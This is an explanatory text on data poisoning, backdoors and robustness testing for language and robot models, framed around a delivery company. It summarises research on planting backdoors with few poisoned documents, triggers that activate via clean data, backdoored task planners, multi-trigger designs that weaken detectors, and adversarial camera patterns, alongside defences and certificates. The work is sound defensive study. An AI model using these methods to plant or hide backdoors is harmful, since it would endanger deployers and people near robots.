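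Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models. The training sets included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. If the backdoor worked, a model would output gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

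The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on new data. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

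One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned data.

Bühler and Schutera mention a community collection of about 22,900 robot recordings. If an attacker needs to poison the same percentage as in their experiment, about 1%, that would be roughly 230 recordings. If the attacker needs only the same number as in the experiment, three might be enough. They tested only one dataset size, so their results can't show which is right.

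Other experiments don't fit the constant-number pattern. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. On its own, this comparison could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples already had the full effect. The experiment also poisoned 40% of the data, which makes it very different from the conditions that Souly and colleagues tested.

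More poisoned data doesn't always help the attacker either. *TrapVLA* (2026) planted backdoors in robot models to cause specific failures, such as closing the gripper too early, and found that adding poisoned data did not consistently make the backdoor easier to learn. The behaviour probably matters, since holding an arm in one position is much simpler to learn than carrying an object to a new place. A company therefore shouldn't assume that 250 documents or three recordings is a universal threshold.

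It can find out which pattern applies to its own system by training on a few mixtures:

| Clean recordings | Poisoned recordings | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 3 | 0.93% |
| 640 | 3 | 0.47% |
| 640 | 6 | 0.93% |

If the backdoor is equally strong in the first two rows, the number of poisoned recordings matters more than their percentage. If it is weaker in the second row but recovers in the third, the percentage matters more. The test works only if the backdoor succeeds some of the time in the first row, because a change is hard to detect when the success rate starts near 0 or 100%. Every mixture also needs several training runs.

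The company should test the policy it will deploy, after all stages of training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened some of their backdoors. The backdoors they planted in the first stage of training also did not survive later training to turn the language model into an assistant. But in one of the simulations by Huang and colleagues, 5,000 extra training steps on clean robot data lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, while success at the normal tasks fell by five percentage points.

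### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can activate a backdoor that the poisoned data alone does not produce. A company might therefore miss a backdoor if it tries to save time by training a small model on a supplier's recordings alone. If it then adds the recordings to its log, expecting the clean data to dilute any remaining poison, the combined data could produce the backdoor.

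In a simple example, researchers fine-tuned a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. This rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4. The network still classified almost none of the test images as 7 when they had no patch.

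In the first training set, every image of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 was labelled 7, so the network could learn to label these shapes 7 while relying little on the patch. The clean images helped because they showed the same shapes with their correct labels, which left the patch as the only feature that could explain the wrong labels. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, because they did not show the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels.

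But the backdoor was always partly present. When the patch appeared on the digits 0 to 4, the network almost always classified them as 7, with or without the extra clean data. A test on those digits would have found the problem from the start. Testers should therefore try the trigger on every kind of input, including kinds they didn't poison.

The effect was more complete in a language model. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model never answered in German after training on these lists alone. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it used German for 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps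 as the largest mixture had no such effect, so the longer training was not the cause.

They explain this with a simplified regression model that has two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the trained model shows in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The name is a small part of each example, so c is much larger than a, and the model links the behaviour to the task unless clean examples rule that out.

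With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

| Clean examples | L if they match the poisoned task (q = 1) | L if they are unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The last two rows also show that most of the effect comes from the first few thousand matching examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, even 100,000 clean ones would raise L to just 25%. The formula captures the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned examples were enough without any clean data in a smaller language model. Clarke and colleagues also found that extra clean data eventually weakens the backdoor, once a training step includes less than one poisoned example on average.

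Suppose every recording the delivery company buys from the supplier shows the patterned bag and a driver who fails to stop. The policy could link the wrong command to the tint of the supplier's camera, which is absent from the images its own robots record. If the supplier also sells ordinary recordings made with the same camera, in which drivers do stop, only the bag explains the difference. The company should therefore run the test on the complete mixture it plans to train on, and repeat it whenever the mixture changes substantially. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested robot models, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be.

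### Backdoors in task planners

Some robots use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in such planners. They left the language model unchanged and poisoned only a small set of added parameters that adapts it to a particular robot. A company that checks the language model carefully could therefore still install a backdoor along with the added parameters.

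Researchers tested the planner with and without the trigger, then ran its plans in a household simulator and on a real robot in the laboratory. With one made-up trigger word, the planner always produced a plan to cut a person's hand. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) describes the laboratory demonstration, in which the robot mimicked cutting a model hand instead of a plastic apple.

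The attack can use up to 20 different trigger words, any one of which can activate it. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that this weakens many existing detection methods, which look for a single strong link between one trigger and one output. Spreading the poisoned data over many triggers makes each link harder to spot. A tester should measure the success rate for each trigger separately, since an average could hide one that works every time among several that don't.

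A planner also makes it possible to catch the attack before the robot moves. In *PROTEA* (2026), a second language model judges each step of the plan, using a record of what has already happened. As gHale explains, throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. The dataset for testing this defence needs to contain benign plans as well as malicious ones, and it does, because a judge that rejected every plan would score perfectly on malicious plans alone.

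### Does this particular model have a backdoor?

All the tests above use a trigger the tester knows, and they measure how easily someone could poison a training method. A company that has bought a finished model, or trained one on data it doesn't fully trust, wants to know whether that particular model contains a backdoor. This is much harder to test, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

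The number of possible triggers is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion sequences of three words. If the trigger is a robot arm's starting position, as in the work of Guo and colleagues, an arm with six joints and only 20 settings per joint has 64 million possible triggers. Trying them all at 30 seconds each would take about 61 years. Triggers can also be objects, patterns or combinations of these. A robot that stops for 1,000 different bags may still fail to stop for the one the attacker chose.

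A trigger that works on the suspect model but not on a clean one is strong evidence of a backdoor, but an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that there is none. Searching works better if similar triggers also activate the backdoor. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues found that poisoning initially made a language model react to some similar triggers too. Further clean training quickly removed those extra reactions while the backdoor itself faded slowly, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

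Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that buyers of robot models often can't inspect the training data. Their defence instead monitors the model's internal uncertainty while it runs. *TMT* (2026) also looks for signs of an active backdoor during operation, and it detected every activation in its real-robot tests without a false alarm. But the researchers planted the backdoors in these tests themselves, so the results show only how well the monitors detect those attacks. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a purchased model is clean.

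A company that has the training data can find a trigger more easily, because the trigger must usually be somewhere in that data. The delivery company can train a policy on its own log alone, run it on the supplier's recordings, and list the moments when the policy would stop but the recorded driver continued. This could reveal recordings in which a driver passes someone with a patterned bag, but it would miss a clean-label attack like the red square.

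The fewer poisoned recordings it takes to plant a trigger, the more recordings an inspector has to check. If three are enough, as in the robot-arm study, an inspector who checks a random 32 of the 323 recordings has only a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check 204, and would still have to recognise a poisoned recording on sight. The company can make records of where the data came from a condition of release, which would at least let the inspector start with the least trusted source.

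## Testing faulty and manipulated inputs during operation

Testing faulty inputs takes less computation than testing corrupted training data, because the tester trains one model on sound data and then runs it on as many damaged copies of the test data as needed. The model stays the same, so a difference between two scores can't come from a different training run.

### Simulating a broken sensor

To simulate a fault, the tester changes recorded readings before they reach the model. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for ten common faults. The formulas apply after each sensor's readings are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the table, x is the correct rescaled reading, s is the severity of the fault from 0 to 1, and u rises from 0 to 1 over the window of readings that the model receives at once.

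| Fault | What the model receives instead of x |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | x + 3s |
| Added noise | x plus a random number with standard deviation 3s |
| Steady drift | x + 3su |
| Accelerating drift | x + 3su² |
| Wrong scale | x(1 + 2s) |
| Growing scale error | x(1 + 2su) |
| Spikes | With probability 0.3s, x plus a random number between −3 and 3 |
| Hard saturation | x, cut off at ±3(1 − s) |
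| Soft saturation | The same, but 40% of the excess beyond the limit remains |
| Stuck value | 3s, whatever x is |

A tester should convert the severities into real units. If the delivery robot's distance readings have a standard deviation of 4 metres, the mildest severity in the study, 0.05, shifts them by 0.6 metres (0.05 × 3 × 4). A half-metre offset could already make the robot brake late, but it would be smaller than any shift the study tested.

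The drift formulas restart from zero in every window, so they suit a fault that develops within seconds. When a sensor drifts over several weeks, its error is almost constant within one window, so the tester can imitate the drift by using the constant offset and raising s from one day's data to the next.

In a *dropout*, readings stop arriving, and the result depends on what the robot's software substitutes for them. If it substitutes a distance of 0 metres, the robot stops as if an obstacle were against its bumper. If it repeats the last reading, the effect is the same as a stuck sensor, and the robot may drive on towards a pedestrian. The test should use the same substitute as the real software.

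### Scoring a model across faults and severities

Brandt and colleagues built these faults into a benchmark for *virtual sensors*, models that estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. Its nine datasets cover two sizes of air-pollution particle, heart rate from a wristband, the charge of a battery, a concentration in a simulated chemical plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of racing cars in three sets of recordings. The benchmark corrupts one sensor channel at a time and applies every fault at 20 severities, which gives 1,200 settings for the wristband's six channels.

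The relative score is

rPC = average error over all faults, channels and severities / error on clean data

A score of 1 means no loss on average, and 2 means the error doubled. Brandt and colleagues tested two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and four neural networks. They also tested three defences, one at a time, on one of the networks, a transformer called TST. *Adversarial training* trains the network on inputs with small changes chosen to increase its error. *Sensor dropout* blanks out whole channels at random during training. *Fault pretraining* first teaches the network to reconstruct signals damaged by simulated faults.

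The table gives geometric means over the nine datasets. In the two error columns, a value of 1 would mean that a model had the lowest error of all nine models on every dataset.

| Model | Error on clean data | rPC | Error with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
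| TST | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| TST with adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| TST with sensor dropout | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| TST with fault pretraining | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.32 |

XGBoost held up best of the six models without a special defence. Its error rose by 28%, while the error of ModernTCN, the most accurate model on clean data, more than doubled. XGBoost also had the best average rank for error with faults, although CatBoost was slightly ahead on the geometric mean. A likely reason for XGBoost's robustness is that a tree only checks whether a reading is above or below certain thresholds, so making a faulty reading more extreme has no effect once it has passed the last threshold. This does not protect against faulty training labels, which boosted trees can memorise.

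All three defences improved the relative score, rPC, but they also raised the average error on clean data, by 33% for adversarial training, 27% for sensor dropout and 20% for fault pretraining. A worse clean result makes rPC look better, as it does with percentage degradation. The actual error with faults fell by 11% with fault pretraining and by only 3% with adversarial training, and it rose by 10% with sensor dropout. The effect on clean data varied between datasets, and adversarial training reduced the clean error on three of the nine. Brandt and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

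Sensor dropout did much better when the tester assumed that a separate detector finds the broken sensor and replaces its readings with their training average. The error then rose by only 3.4%, the best relative result on every dataset. But the model started from a higher error, and with one sensor missing, its error was about 31% above that of the undefended TST with every sensor working.

As a worst-case measure, Brandt and colleagues also report the lowest severity at which any fault makes a model no better than always guessing the training average. Every model reached that point on at least one dataset. For tyre temperature, XGBoost's error rose by only 19% on average, but one fault made it no better than that guess even at the mildest severity. That fault was probably a stuck sensor, because it provides no information at any severity.

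The ranking also changed between datasets. With faulty inputs, ModernTCN had the lowest error for heart rate and the highest for tyre temperature. The delivery company should therefore run the test on its own sensors. The benchmark corrupts only one channel at a time, so the company should also add cases in which several sensors fail together, such as when a loose cable cuts off both distance and speed.

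### One pattern added to every camera image

An attacker with access to the camera feed can choose a change that does more harm than a random fault. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that adds the same faint pattern to every image. The attacker computes the pattern in advance from recorded demonstrations, so the attack needs no further computation once the robot is running. Starting with a blank pattern, a program measures how each pixel affects the policy's loss over all the recordings, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. No pixel may change by more than 16 levels out of 256.

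They compared five methods of behaviour cloning. Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs one action for each observation. LSTM-GMM also uses earlier observations and outputs a probability distribution over actions. Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate actions and picks the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. VQ-BeT picks short movements from a learned vocabulary and then adjusts them.

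A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube, move a can into a bin, or fit a square nut onto a rod. The table shows the success rates in 150 trials without the attack and 150 with it.

| Method | Cube | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
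| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit behaviour cloning lost little performance on the cube task, perhaps because it compares many candidate actions. Its results for the can and the nut do not show that it is robust, because it rarely succeeded at those tasks to begin with. Every other method failed almost completely at both.

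These attacks used the exact parameters of the target policy. Kalra and colleagues also tried each pattern on policies it wasn't made for, with random noise of the same strength as a control. The next table gives success rates for the nut, excluding implicit behaviour cloning.

| Policy under attack | Random noise | Pattern made for another policy of the same type | Most harmful pattern made for a different method |
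|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 64% | 7% | 4% |
| LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 96% | 12% | 87% |
| VQ-BeT | 68% | 10% | 22% |

So keeping the parameters secret gives little protection on this task if the attacker knows the method. Patterns made for Diffusion Policy did the most harm to the other three methods, but patterns made for those methods did little harm to Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy was more vulnerable with the can, where a pattern made for vanilla behaviour cloning reduced its success rate to 31%.

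On the easy cube task, patterns hardly carried over except to LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to as low as 11%. Random noise alone reduced it to 41%, so an attacker could cause almost two thirds of that fall without any skill.

The attacker in these tests changes the images after the camera has taken them. Someone who can only put up a printed board at a crossing has far less control over the pixels, so the results probably overstate what that person could do.

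### How small errors add up over a task

A test on separate images can make a policy look much safer than it is. Suppose a task takes 220 steps and one wrong action ruins it. If each action is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is

(1 − p)²²⁰

A camera fault that lowers the accuracy per image from 99.9% to 99% would reduce the robot's chance of success from 80% to 11%.

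Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Real faults tend to cause several errors in a row. If 1% of the actions are wrong, in runs of ten, a run begins at only about 0.1% of the steps, and the chance of a task without errors is again about 80%. But a run does more harm than a single error, which the robot can often correct at the next step.

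One error can also cause the next by taking the robot somewhere its training data doesn't cover. If a policy is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary images and, in the extreme case, every action after its first mistake is also wrong, it takes an average of about 23 wrong actions in 220 steps, instead of 0.22. The error rate on recorded images would still be 0.1%, because the next image in a recording always follows from what the human driver did.

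Deviations can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls is stable. If a deviation grew by 5% per step, 1 millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps. According to the same paper, expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations can prevent this growth. The problem tends to be milder when states and actions are separate and countable, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier theory.

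An experiment in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, deliberately let errors build up in a model that predicts future camera images as well as actions. The model received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97% to 54% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the longest tasks.

Ordinary image noise also lowers success more on long tasks. In one set of results in *StableVLA* (2026), the same noise reduced success from 96% to 93% on a group of tasks with different objects, and from 93% to 29% on a group of long tasks. Length alone doesn't explain the larger drop, because a robot with a 93% chance of completing each of two tasks in a row would complete both 86% of the time. Early errors may have made the later stages harder, or the long tasks may be more difficult in other ways.

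### Damaged images in robot and driving tests

Early benchmarks such as ImageNet-C (2018) scored classifiers on individual photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. Newer ones have a robot attempt a whole task. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, under 22 disturbances at three severities. Ten disturbances affect what the camera sees, and the rest affect the instruction, the robot's measurements of its own position, its commands or the objects around it. For each of five random seeds, each model attempted each task once undisturbed and once under each disturbance at each severity, for a total of 93,800 attempts.

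The models succeeded in 79 to 97% of clean attempts and 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. Covering 10 to 40% of the image did the most harm, reducing the models' success rate to 33% of its clean level on average. Random errors in the measured position and angle of the robot's hand reduced it to 39% of that level.

Motion blur affected the models very differently. π0.5, the model with the highest overall score, kept 67% of its success rate on clean inputs under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three levels. Since the strong blur was three times as wide as the mild blur, it would be odd for it to do no further harm, so part of TBD-VLA's loss may come from some other difference between the clean and disturbed runs. A tester can check for this by running the disturbance software with the severity set to zero, which should reproduce the clean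 score.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models on camera images damaged in nine ways, including blur, darkness, compression, fog and snow. In the main test, each model plans the next four seconds of driving in 12,146 recorded scenes and scores up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The models' ranking on undamaged images was a poor guide to their ranking in snow, where 17 of 55 pairs of models changed order. AutoVLA fell from 89.5 points to 56.9, while ReCogDrive-8B fell only from 90.9 to 85.1.

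Fu and colleagues also trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. This reduced its average loss under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering its score on clean images. The result looks better than those of the defences for virtual sensors, but the test used the same two corruptions as the training, at the same strength. The benefit was smaller under three other corruptions, and almost all of it came from motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training. The delivery company could use this kind of training to cheaply prepare its robot for the faults it expects, but shouldn't count on protection against others.

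A small drop in score can also mean that a model hardly uses its camera. Fu and colleagues measured camera use by replacing every image with plain grey. They cite an early version of the driving model NoRD, which lost only 0.3 points on average under compression, noise and motion blur but scored just 76.6 with clean images. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports that on another driving dataset, the measured error depends largely on the car's own state, such as its speed.

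The robot arms in *LIBERO-VPro* had a similar weakness. They succeeded in 81 to 93% of attempts when the benchmark hid the target object at various stages of the task. But when a different object stood in the target's usual place, no model succeeded in more than about 22%. The models had apparently learned where to reach rather than how to identify the object. The delivery company should also test its robot with the grey images. If the robot still stops at most crossings, it has probably learned to stop at certain places rather than for people.

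In Fu and colleagues' main test, a bad plan doesn't change what the model sees next, so the test can't show errors building up. *SWIFT* (2026) used a simulator where errors can build up, and delayed a driving model's commands so that each one was based on an old image. The car completed 52% of its routes with a delay of 0.1 seconds and fewer than 1% with a delay of one second. It also made only one decision per second at the longer delay, so old images weren't the only cause of the drop.

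The amount of delay that is safe depends on the task. In the *LIBERO-VPro* tests on a real robot arm, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in all ten attempts without a delay, but in only two of ten when one camera lagged by a single planning cycle. With the same lag, it succeeded in all ten attempts at a shorter task, moving a box sideways. A delivery robot that travels towards a standing pedestrian at 1 metre a second and uses images one second old is a metre closer than its images show, so the company should include delays in its staged crossings.

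Staging every fault would be slow and sometimes dangerous. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes tests of camera and laser-sensor faults in three settings: recorded data, the car's real hardware connected to a test system, and real driving. The company can follow the same order and test on the pavement only the faults that the robot has already handled in the first two settings.

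## Proving a limit on the damage

Testing attacks shows only how much damage those particular attacks can do. If the company's simulated annotator needs 40 flipped labels to change one of the robot's decisions, a better choice of labels might do it with 10. A *certificate* is a proof that no corruption within a stated budget can change a prediction or score by more than a stated amount. If the company could prove that no set of up to nine flips changes the decision, it would know that the smallest successful attack takes between 10 and 40. A better attack or a better proof would narrow that range.

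### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works with almost any kind of model:

1. Calculate a number from the content of each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, let all k models vote and output the most common answer.
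4. Calculate from the votes how many changes to the training data the answer is certain to survive.

Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, the model trained on that part, and at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 70 votes for "pedestrian", 20 for "cyclist" and 10 for other answers. The most damaging change turns a vote for "pedestrian" into a vote for "cyclist", which narrows the gap by two. After 24 such changes, "pedestrian" still wins by 46 to 44. After 25, the vote is tied and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. No attacker can therefore change the answer by adding or removing 24 examples.

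In a training set of 50,000 examples, 24 changes amount to 0.048%. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part, so the guarantee covers only 12 altered examples. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models can't guarantee a decision against more than 50 changes, or 0.1%. To guarantee any decision against 500 added examples (1%), the company would need at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 examples.

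Levine and Feizi's results show that models trained on smaller parts of the data perform worse. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certain to get the correct answer.

| Images | Training examples | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
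| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognize that 3,000 models trained on 20 images each still produce accurate results by voting. For the photographs and traffic signs, using more models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee because the models disagreed more often. On a single graphics processor, training took about 75 minutes for all 50 CIFAR-10 models and 13.5 hours for all 3,000 digit models, though the models can train in parallel.

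The delivery company should assign whole recordings, rather than single records, to parts. Otherwise the 100 records in just one of the supplier's recordings would affect about 63 of the 100 models. With whole recordings, the supplier's 30 recordings can change at most 30 votes, so a command is safe from them if at least 81 of the 100 models agree on it. The guarantee is weaker in rare situations. The training data contains only 160 stops for cyclists, so even if they are spread at random, about a fifth of the parts will contain none. Votes about cyclists will often be close, and a close vote is guaranteed to withstand only a few poisoned recordings.

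Voting has an advantage against backdoors because the robot can calculate a new certificate for every image. Suppose a person with the patterned bag appears and 95 models vote "continue". Without the supplier's recordings, at least 65 would still have voted that way, so those recordings didn't decide the command. The company can draw this conclusion without knowing the trigger, but the robot has to run 100 models ten times a second. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to language models, including the commands that AI agents send to software tools. In its tests of practical backdoor attacks, splitting and voting reduced the attacks' measured success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

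The proof holds only if each model depends on its own part of the data and no other. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model. They also calculated the constants for rescaling the images separately for each part. An engineer who rescales distance readings by the average of the whole log would let one record influence all 100 models, which would invalidate the guarantee.

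If an attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. A flipped label then counts as one change instead of two. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and gave a guarantee against 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the total.

### Proofs about changed labels

Random label errors can themselves provide a guarantee. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a procedure that flips each training label with probability q, trains a model and records its prediction. Repeating this many times and taking the most common answer is called *randomised smoothing*. A few deliberate flips make little difference among so many random ones, so they can't overturn a large majority. With two categories, if a share p of the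 models votes for the winner, the answer is certain to survive r flips as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

When p = 99%, this guarantees that up to 19 flips won't change the prediction if q = 40%, but it guarantees nothing against even one flip if q = 10%. More noise protects against more flips, but it also makes the models worse and a 99% majority harder to reach. A more exact calculation roughly doubles the number of flips covered by the guarantee.

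Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of models by using least-squares regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the inputs. This lets them calculate a limit on the vote directly in about the time an ordinary prediction takes. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certain to be classified correctly after any 175 flips. The voting method later guaranteed the same for more than twice as many flips. In a test with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, they found attacks of at most 23 flips that changed more than 99% of an ordinary model's test predictions. Their own model was certain to classify 81.3% of the test photographs correctly after any 23 flips.

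The weighted sum also allows an exact answer without added noise. To find the worst k label changes for a prediction, a program only has to pick the k labels whose changes would move the sum furthest in the harmful direction. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) used this method to count the test predictions that no choice of k wrong labels could change, on the tasks of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and classifying people by income.

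| Labels that may be wrong | Digit predictions that can't change | Income predictions that can't change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| 1% | 84.4% | 50.7% |
| 2% | 60.8% | 23.3% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 1.7% |

At 2%, someone who chose which labels to flip could therefore change any one of about 39% of the digit predictions, though different predictions might require different flips. The program checked 1,000 income predictions in 45 seconds. It also lets the tester limit which labels can be wrong and in which direction. For example, the delivery company could assume that only the stops reviewed by one annotator are in doubt and that errors only turn "stop" into "continue". These limits leave fewer ways to change a prediction, so the program can certify more predictions.

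For other linear classifiers, the exact number is much harder to find. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, look for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's answer for one chosen input. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they therefore calculate lower and upper limits on the number.

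The lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must change comes from splitting the training data into parts, finding the exact minimum for each and adding the results. A set of changes that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, training a classifier and counting the original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels is one way to reach the attacker's goal, so the true minimum can't be higher than that count.

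The range between the limits can be wide. For a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the lower limit averaged 87 labels (0.1%) and the upper limit averaged 2,542 (3.2%). The lower limit was zero for about 85% of the test inputs, so it guaranteed nothing for them. The upper limit can still be a useful warning. In one case, changing two training labels was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

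Neither limit applies directly to the company's own training program. A real classifier rarely fits every label when the data is noisy, so its prediction might change after fewer flips than the lower limit. It may also choose a different boundary from the attacker's. Gupta and colleagues made the changes behind the upper limit in the census data and trained new classifiers, which gave the attacker's answer only about a third of the time.

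### Proofs about decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) checks an ordinary tree-learning algorithm without changing it. It assumes that an attacker may have added up to n of the training examples. If the tree gives the same answer no matter which n or fewer examples are removed, the attacker had no influence on that answer.

Training a new tree for every possible set of removals quickly becomes impossible. With 13 examples and up to two removals there are 92 possible training sets, and with 1,000 examples and up to ten removals there are about 10²³. The program Antidote instead tracks the range of values that the removals could produce. Suppose a leaf contains seven examples labelled "white" and two labelled "black". If any two examples are removed, the share of white lies between 5/7 and 1, so the leaf always predicts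 white. Antidote also keeps every question that could become the best one after some removal, and it follows only the branches that the input being tested could take.

The ranges are sometimes wider than necessary, so Antidote may fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe. It is therefore not *complete*, but it is *sound*, because everything it proves is true. In one test, trees with two levels of questions learned from 13,007 images to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions were safe from 64 added images (0.5%), taking about 800 seconds each on average.

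Proofs take much longer for deeper trees. With black-and-white images and the same budget, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for one level of questions to 933 seconds for four. With greyscale images and three levels, every attempt timed out, even at a budget of 0.05%. The delivery company could use such proofs with a simple tree for a few important crossings, but not for each of the robot's decisions.

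*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a sound and complete certification method for models trained by gradient descent. The method writes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. So far it has produced exact results only for small linear models, and each result applies to one random seed and one order of the training data.

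### Guarantees for policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies splitting and voting to offline reinforcement learning. The method divides the training recordings into parts, keeping each recording whole, then trains a policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A certificate for a single action guarantees that the action stays the same in a particular situation, such as braking when a pedestrian is ahead. A certificate for the total reward gives the lowest total the combined policy could get over a whole run.

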